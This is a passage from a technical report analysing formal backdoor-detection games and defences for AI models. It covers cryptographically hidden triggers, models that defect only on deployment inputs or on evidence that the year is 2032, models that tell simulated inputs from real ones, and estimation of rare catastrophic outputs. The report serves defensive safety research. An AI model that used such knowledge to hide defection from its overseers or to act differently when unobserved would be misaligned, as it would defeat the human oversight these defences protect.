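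Kaneko treats the collection of representative triggers as a separate problem. A defender who has the model's weights still has to find these triggers, and an attacker can make them sparse or hard to recognise. In one version of the second experiment, the defender used an existing tool to search the backdoored model for likely trigger strings, then labelled inputs by whether the model misbehaved on them. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, it needed about one step more data, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

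For rare triggers, this separate problem may be most of the difficulty. If triggers have probability 10⁻⁹ under D, a defender would have to search about ten trillion ordinary inputs to collect 10,000 triggers, and would still need a way to recognise them. If triggers lie outside the support of D, ordinary data never contains one. Deceptive alignment also falls outside the theorem unless some of the training data labels the inputs on which the model should defect.

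### Triggers that look like natural features

Labelling triggers assumes there is a fact about which inputs are triggers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a defender who examines the training set can't separate triggers from natural features. They support this with examples rather than a theorem.

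In one example, hats were pasted onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the labels were left unchanged. Models trained on these pictures then tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat. A cat in a hat is unusual, but a real photograph could show one. In another example, an ordinary model was trained on unaltered data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture made this model classify the picture as a tennis ball, so the data contained a working trigger that no attacker had planted.

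The backdoor game avoids this ambiguity by defining a trigger relative to f. If f already responds to tennis balls in this way, a picture with a tennis ball is a trigger only if f* classifies it differently from f. But the defender doesn't have f, and must infer its output by assuming that the class is simple compared with 1/ε. This is consistent with Khaddaj and colleagues' claim that every defence needs some assumption.

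They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. Their defence finds the training examples with the strongest feature and removes them. This suits a planted pattern, which has to appear in the training data to have any effect. If a model defects on an event that never occurred in training, the defence has no examples to find.

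### How common the ordinary draw is

The table compares the sources of triggers in these models. "Ordinary" means drawn from the same distribution as clean inputs.

| Model | Who or what fixes the trigger | Where the trigger can lie | What the defender can sample or inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Random draw | Ordinary | Inputs from D, labelled by the suspect function |
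| Hanneke and colleagues | Random draw, which the attacker sees | Ordinary | A partly poisoned training set |
| Pichler and colleagues | Random draw from a distribution the attacker chooses | Partly or wholly outside the clean distribution | Depends on the type of detector |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Attacker alters any input | Close to that input, with negligible total probability under D | Clean data and the model |
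| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Attacker | Anywhere in the region that D covers | Clean labelled data and the model's answers |
| Kaneko | Random draw, with a secret rule deciding which draws are triggers | A distribution that the attacker can fill with triggers | The same distribution, with triggers labelled |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | Attacker adds a pattern to any input | Any input with the pattern | The poisoned training set |

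The claim that formal models usually draw triggers from ordinary inputs is therefore too broad. It fits the first two rows, which share a method of proof, but most of the others let the attacker choose the trigger. Being able to choose the trigger doesn't always mean being able to place it outside the support of D. The results of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues allow the attacker to choose the trigger, but only within the support. Smoothing can allow triggers outside it too, but only if they are close enough to inputs that the model handles correctly.

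### A negative result that needs no shift

Christiano and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.5 that no efficient defence exists for large circuits, using a trigger x* drawn uniformly from all n-bit strings. The backdoored circuit differs from the original only at x*, so ε is 2⁻ⁿ. The obstacle is entirely computational, because d grows only polynomially with n and a defender with unlimited computing power could therefore win almost every game by voting.

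The attacker uses two cryptographic tools. The first is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker can "puncture" the key at x*, leaving a key that computes the function everywhere else but gives no usable information about its output at x*. The second is an obfuscator, which rewrites circuits so that, if two circuits give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which one was rewritten.

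The original f is an obfuscated circuit for a pseudorandom function with a random key. For f*, the attacker punctures the key at x*, writes in the opposite of f's output there, and obfuscates the result. The proof then turns an innocent pair into a backdoored one by three changes that an efficient defender can't notice:

1. Replace the innocent input x with x*, keeping f. Both are uniform draws made independently of f, so the pair has exactly the same distribution as before.
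2. Replace f with an obfuscated circuit that uses the punctured key and has the correct output at x* written in. It behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscator hides the replacement.
3. Reverse the output written in at x*. The punctured key doesn't help the defender tell the right value from the wrong one.

Only replacing x with x* requires innocent inputs and triggers to come from the same distribution. The changes to the circuit work for any x* chosen without using the secret key. This has two consequences that Christiano and colleagues don't draw.

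If both inputs come from Q, replacing one with the other still leaves the distribution of the pair unchanged. The theorem therefore also holds for the equally novel comparison, as long as the attacker can sample Q efficiently without using the key. In that version, the defender can do no better than guess, just as in the standard game.

If the trigger comes from Q and the innocent input from D, the defender may notice the replacement of x with x*, but can't notice the changes to the circuit. An efficient defender's chance of winning is therefore at most 1/2 + TV(D, Q)/2, plus a negligible amount. This is the best that a novelty detector could achieve with exact knowledge of both distributions. For example, if Q is uniform over the strings that begin with 1, the limit is 75%. A defender can reach it by rejecting every such string, without examining the circuit.

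## Giving the defender deployment inputs or training on simulated ones

From here on, Q is the distribution of real deployment inputs, and both the trigger and the innocent input come from it. The voting defence breaks down under a shift from D to Q because it learns how f behaves on inputs from D but has to predict its behaviour on an input from Q. One remedy is to collect the samples in deployment, and another is to add simulated deployment inputs to training. Bounds without a named source are short derivations from the voting proof, not published theorems.

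### Sampling from deployment

A defender can draw the samples for each vote from Q and label them by running f′. The trigger and the samples then come from the same distribution, so the prediction at x* is as accurate as in the standard game, however far Q is from D.

The difficulty is now contamination. Let ρ be the probability that f* differs from f on a deployment input. The proof still holds with ρ in place of ε, so the defender loses at most a fraction 15dρ of games. For d = 10⁶, this bound is 1.5% when ρ is 10⁻⁹, but it exceeds the 50% that guessing would lose once ρ is above one in 30 million. The game's limit on disagreement doesn't keep ρ small, because ε covers only inputs drawn from D.

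This defence still works well when the harmless inputs change. Suppose 5% of users start writing in a language that never appeared in training, and the model defects on one deployment input in a billion. The density ratio then has no finite bound w, so the original defence has no guarantee. A defender who samples from deployment still loses at most 1.5% of games.

If the model defects on most deployment inputs, the learned copies defect too. In the deployment-bit example, f* gives the wrong answer on all of Q. A learner given those answers reproduces them, so every vote agrees with f* and the defender accepts every trigger. The same would happen from 2032 onwards with a model that defected whenever its input contained good evidence of the year.

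Correct labels from another source would remove the contamination. For d = 10⁶, a learner with 200 million correctly labelled deployment inputs mislabels a new one at most 0.5% of the time, and this bound doesn't depend on ρ. But at a minute per input, the labelling would take more than three million hours, and someone would have to know the right answer for every input.

Even when ρ is small enough, a trigger may appear before the defender has collected enough inputs. At ρ = 10⁻⁹, a single vote needs about 200 million deployment inputs, which have an 18% chance of including a trigger. Collecting fresh samples for 2,000 votes takes 400 billion inputs, which contain about 400 triggers on average, so the model would have defected hundreds of times before the defender judged its first input.

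The defender can avoid this delay by using traffic that an earlier model received, since only the labels have to come from f′. This works if the new model's inputs follow the same distribution as the old traffic, but not for a date trigger, because no traffic from before 2032 contains the evidence that activates the backdoor.

### Mixing simulated deployment into training

Developers can limit ρ by training on inputs that imitate deployment. Suppose a share λ of training inputs comes from Q and the rest from D. Then any set of inputs is at most 1/λ times as probable under Q as under the mixture, so if f and f* differ on at most a fraction ε of the mixture, they differ on at most a fraction ε/λ of Q. The defender therefore loses at most a fraction 15dε/λ of games, whether the samples come from the mixture or from Q alone. The table uses d = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹.

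| Simulated share of training, λ | The model can defect on at most this fraction of Q | Defender loses at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3% |
| 10% | 10⁻⁸ | 15% |
| 5% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 30% |
| 1% | 10⁻⁷ | 50% (guess) |

The calculation assumes that training enforces agreement on the whole mixture. If the developers gave the simulated inputs to the defender but never trained on them, the density ratio would still be at most 1/λ, but f* could defect on every simulated input and contaminate almost every sample. Enforcing agreement also requires whoever grades the answers to notice defections.

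A backdoor that responds to every deployment input is much easier to exclude. In the deployment-bit example, f* differs from f on every simulated input, so it violates the disagreement bound once λ exceeds ε. One simulated input in a million would be enough. Only backdoors that respond to a small part of Q require the larger shares in the table.

All of this assumes a perfect simulation. Suppose instead that the simulation never produces the kinds of input that make up a share τ of real deployment inputs, but is accurate for the rest. The defence may fail on every input in that share, so the bound on the loss rate rises by up to about τ. With λ = 10% and τ = 5%, the bound rises from 15% to about 19%. The bound also rises if the simulation produces inputs in the wrong proportions. If it produces some kinds half as often as real users do, the bound rises from 15% to 30%.

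The evidence that models recognise tests suggests τ could be large. If simulated inputs were as easy to tell from real ones as the test transcripts in the study by Li and colleagues, τ would have to be at least 0.53, and the bound would be worse than guessing. Replayed conversations should give a smaller τ, but they don't yet cover live tools well.

A small τ can be misleading too, because the 19% is an average over triggers drawn from all of Q. Training removes defection wherever the simulation is convincing, so a model that still defects afterwards may do so only on the remaining 5%. The defender could then miss every trigger. The calculation is therefore more informative about backdoors whose location is unrelated to the simulation than about a model that looks for signs of simulation.

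Date triggers are harder still. One in a million of the randomised forgeries described earlier convinced the model that the year was 2032, so even a training set consisting entirely of them would give a λ of 10⁻⁶ for convincing inputs. This is far below the 3% at which the general guarantee becomes better than guessing. Training on this set would exclude a model that defected on all convincing evidence, but not one that also required a rarer condition.

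### Declining to answer

Unlabelled deployment inputs can be useful because they show where the training data don't determine the right answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that may decline to answer. The learner receives n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled deployment inputs. It must make few mistakes on the deployment inputs it answers and decline few inputs from the training distribution.

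In the earlier example of cutoff functions, suppose the training labels are 0 up to 4 and 1 from 8 onwards. The functions that fit these labels disagree only on 5, 6 and 7. The learner needs to see the deployment inputs to decide whether to answer in that gap. It can answer everything if deployment inputs rarely fall there, but if many of them are 6s, it should decline those.

For a general class, the algorithm first fits a function h to the training labels. It then searches the class for another function that agrees with h on the training inputs but differs from it on many deployment inputs. It declines every input on which the two differ, and repeats the search until it finds no such function. The true function also fits the training labels, so if h were still wrong on many of the answered inputs, the search would have found the true function and continued.

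With high probability, the learner declines at most a fraction

a ≈ √(8d ln(2n)/n)

of inputs from the training distribution, and errs on at most 2a of deployment inputs. This holds for any D and Q, with no density ratio bound. But when d is 10⁶, an a of 1% requires about 2.3 trillion inputs of each kind. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues prove that errors and refusals together cannot in general be much smaller than √(d/n), whereas ordinary learning without a shift achieves about d/n.

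The learner isn't guaranteed to answer many deployment inputs. The share it declines can be as large as the sum of a and the total variation distance between D and Q, so it may decline everything if the supports are disjoint. It must decline everything in the deployment-bit example, where functions that fit the training data perfectly disagree on every input from Q. A novelty detector would also flag all those inputs, but in the earlier example with cutoff functions it would flag the odd numbers, most of which this learner could answer.

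In the backdoor game, the labels come from f′. If the labelled sample is uncontaminated, they match those of f, so the guarantee applies to f as intended. Keeping the sample uncontaminated limits the defender to about 1/(5ε) training inputs per vote, as in the voting defence. For ε = 10⁻⁹, that is 200 million, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The defender would need an ε just below 10⁻¹³ to use 2.3 trillion inputs per vote. The defender could then accept an input only when more than half of the votes answer and agree with f′. This rule would miss at most about 8% of triggers from any Q, but might reject every innocent input.

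A second theorem by Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues covers a fixed batch of inputs, which an adversary may choose after seeing h. The learner sees the whole batch before answering, so early triggers are no harder to handle than later ones if users can wait. But the theorem limits only the share of inputs the learner gets wrong. With 2.3 trillion training inputs and a batch of the same size, it allows mistakes on about 0.6% of the batch, or 14 billion inputs, which could easily include a single trigger.

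### Rejecting a whole deployment distribution

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), the learner accepts or rejects the deployment distribution as a whole. If it accepts, its function must have low error in deployment. It must accept with high probability whenever deployment inputs follow the training distribution, but it may reject under any shift, however slight.

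The usual approach bounds the error by a distance between the two distributions. According to the follow-up *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024), this approach guarantees nothing for polynomial-time learners without strong assumptions about deployment. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan find efficient learners of the new kind for several natural classes of functions, but prove that some efficiently learnable classes have no efficient learner of this kind. If no function in the class is accurate on both distributions, the error bound cannot be lower than a constant multiple of the lowest combined error any function in the class has on the two. As before, f rules out this case in the backdoor game.

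When a suspect model supplies the labels, the learner's acceptance can bound how often that model defects. Suppose the labelled sample contains no input on which f and f* differ. The labels are then correct for both functions, so the learner's guarantee applies with either one as the target. If the learner accepts with an error of at most 1%, the learned function differs from f on at most 1% of deployment inputs and from f* on at most 1%. The model therefore defects on at most 2% of deployment inputs. This argument applies to a model that was fixed before the deployment inputs arrived, as a trained model would be.

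The learner should thus reject if the model defects on more than 2% of deployment inputs. But sampling from deployment is useful only when the model defects on fewer than one in 30 million. Neither guarantee covers a model that defects on one input in a thousand, because the learner can't detect defections that rare, yet they are still too frequent for the votes to be clean. Training on an accurate simulation would cover this range, since with λ = 10% such a model would defect on one training input in 10,000.

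### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Simulated deployment inputs can be useful even if the model almost never classifies them as real, provided developers can measure very small probabilities. Suppose developers construct a distribution M so wide that no set of inputs is more than 10¹² times as probable in deployment as under M. To keep the rate of catastrophe in deployment below 1%, they need its probability under M to be below 10⁻¹⁴, and they could not feasibly draw enough samples to show that.

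Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest using such a distribution to check for deceptive alignment. It would have to give some probability to every possible deployment input. This approach examines the model before deployment instead of judging inputs as they arrive, and it doesn't compare the model with an original function f. But it requires a formal definition of catastrophe, which Wu and Hilton note would have to be very demanding, because a merely incompetent model might otherwise meet it by accident on some strange input from M.

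Estimating a probability can be easier than finding an example. It is infeasible to find an input that the hash function SHA-256 turns into a particular string of bits, but it is easy to estimate that string's probability by treating the output as random. Hilton hopes for something similar with a model that makes several checks before concluding that the year is 2032. An algorithm might find three neurons in the model that would cause a catastrophe if they all fired together. It could then estimate how often that happens from how often each one fires, without constructing a document that passes the checks.

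Wu and Hilton tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, and the "catastrophe" was the model giving its highest score to one particular token. They chose tokens for which this happened with probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as measured on about four billion samples. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

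Some methods searched for inputs that produced the token, then corrected the estimate for having sampled such inputs more often than they normally occur. Another method recorded the model's final internal values on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turned 65,000 records into about four billion artificial ones. The searches gave the best estimates, but they depend on finding examples and would fail on the hash function.

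Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that on the same benchmark the searches often return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust all the estimates before scoring them, but nobody would know those probabilities in a real application. Parulekar and Liu replaced this step with a scoring rule that can handle zeros.

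They also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into more common steps. It starts from typical internal values, keeps those closest to producing the token, copies and perturbs them, and repeats. If half survive each of 20 rounds, the estimate is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. This method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model, under a scoring rule that treated overestimates and underestimates roughly alike. The recombination method did better under a second rule that penalised underestimates much more, because it tends to overestimate. The second rule seems more appropriate for a possible catastrophe.

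Both methods depend on the internal values seen in the samples, so if the model's final internal values never varied in some direction, neither method can produce values that differ in that direction. A model with an internal deployment bit that was 0 in every sample would defeat them, just as it defeats voting. Parulekar and Liu trace some of their method's worst underestimates to a related problem, a mismatch between the distribution they fitted and the tails of the real one.

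### Describing inputs that have not arrived yet

ARC hopes to avoid this by analysing the model's weights directly. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal account of the programme from 2026, describes the plan. Developers would track the structure a model acquires during training and use it to improve an estimator of the model's behaviour. They would then combine the estimator with a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model until that estimate was acceptably low.

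ARC's kind of estimator must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a model is tested on a thousand inputs out of a billion and is harmless on all of them. Ordinary sampling counts this as evidence about the rest, but ARC's kind of estimator updates only its estimates for those thousand unless it finds a reason in the weights for the model to behave the same way on the others. This rule would prevent the error that voting produces with the deployment bit.

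The estimate still depends on the description of the inputs. The post allows developers to learn this description from samples because training may have optimised the model to fool them, whereas natural data has not been optimised to do so. This distinction is reasonable for ordinary requests, such as homework questions and holiday plans, but less convincing for users who choose their inputs to cause harm. Samples of current traffic also cannot by themselves describe future traffic.

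Assumptions about what the samples might have missed can help. Suppose the deployment bit is 0 in all of a billion samples. If every frequency of 1s was equally likely beforehand, the expected probability of a 1 is still about one in a billion. An exact estimator would then assign a catastrophe probability of about 10⁻⁹ to a model that defects whenever the bit is 1, and a developer who required a probability of at most 10⁻¹² would reject the model. But this works only if the description includes the bit, because a new opportunity that nobody thought to include would get no probability.

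The post reports an estimator that beats sampling on average for multilayer networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Trained models have far more structure, and ARC has spent little time on real input distributions. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the plan to flag unusual reasons for an answer, is mostly on hold. According to the post, nobody has yet turned the plan into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

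### The variants that ARC proposed

One could replace the random draw of a trigger from Q with another restriction on the attacker, instead of helping the defender cope with the random trigger. ARC suggests four such restrictions as research topics but proves no theorems about them. This report uses the earlier examples to work out how each would fare when triggers come from Q.

Limiting the attacker's computing power would not help the defender much, because the deployment-bit attack only requires adding one bit to a set or removing it. The attack needs no cryptography or computationally intensive search.

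Requiring the original function to be learned from a dataset could help more. If the defender has the clean data and the learning method always gives the same result, the defender can retrain and compare the new function's output at x′ with f′(x′). This catches every valid trigger, whatever Q is, because the learning method also determines f outside the support of D. In the analogy with deceptive alignment, however, the real training run produced f*, so repeating it would give the defender another copy of the deceptive model.

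ARC also suggests letting the attacker choose any trigger that satisfies some formal condition, provided that checking the condition takes a lot of computation. If ordinary inputs rarely satisfy it and innocent inputs come from D, a defender with unlimited computing power can check each input and reject those that satisfy the condition. The more interesting case is a defender without enough computing power to do this. That defender might be able to catch the model performing the check, but only if the rules require the model to perform it. Otherwise, the attacker could find one suitable input in advance and write it into f*, which would then only need to recognise that input.

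If innocent inputs also satisfy the condition, the variant gives the defender no advantage. The coin-toss attack that defeats every defence when Q is unrestricted still works if the attacker picks a trigger that satisfies the condition, because a condition on the trigger alone cannot break the symmetry between f and f*.

The remaining proposal is to show the defender the attacker's computations, which is analogous to watching a model train. Christiano and colleagues illustrate how powerful this could be with the secret key from their attack on large circuits. A defender who has the key can compute f(x′) and compare it with f′(x′). This works for any trigger, including one the attacker chose by hand or took from outside the support of D.

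In that example, though, the key amounts to a copy of f. The attacker starts from f, so a complete record of the attacker's work would always contain it, and the game would become trivial. The record of a real training run contains data, gradients and earlier versions of the model, but no fully cooperative version of the finished model to compare it with. An early version might have been cooperative, but it would have been less capable, so many differences between its answers and the final model's would be harmless improvements.

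A useful version of the game would therefore have to give the defender the history of f* without revealing f. ARC's 2026 post argues that watching training is necessary, because a finished model could be too scrambled for any efficient analysis. Developers would have to recognise a mechanism, such as a check for deployment, while training was building it, even if the check never changed an answer during training. The post acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure in this way and using it to improve an estimate.
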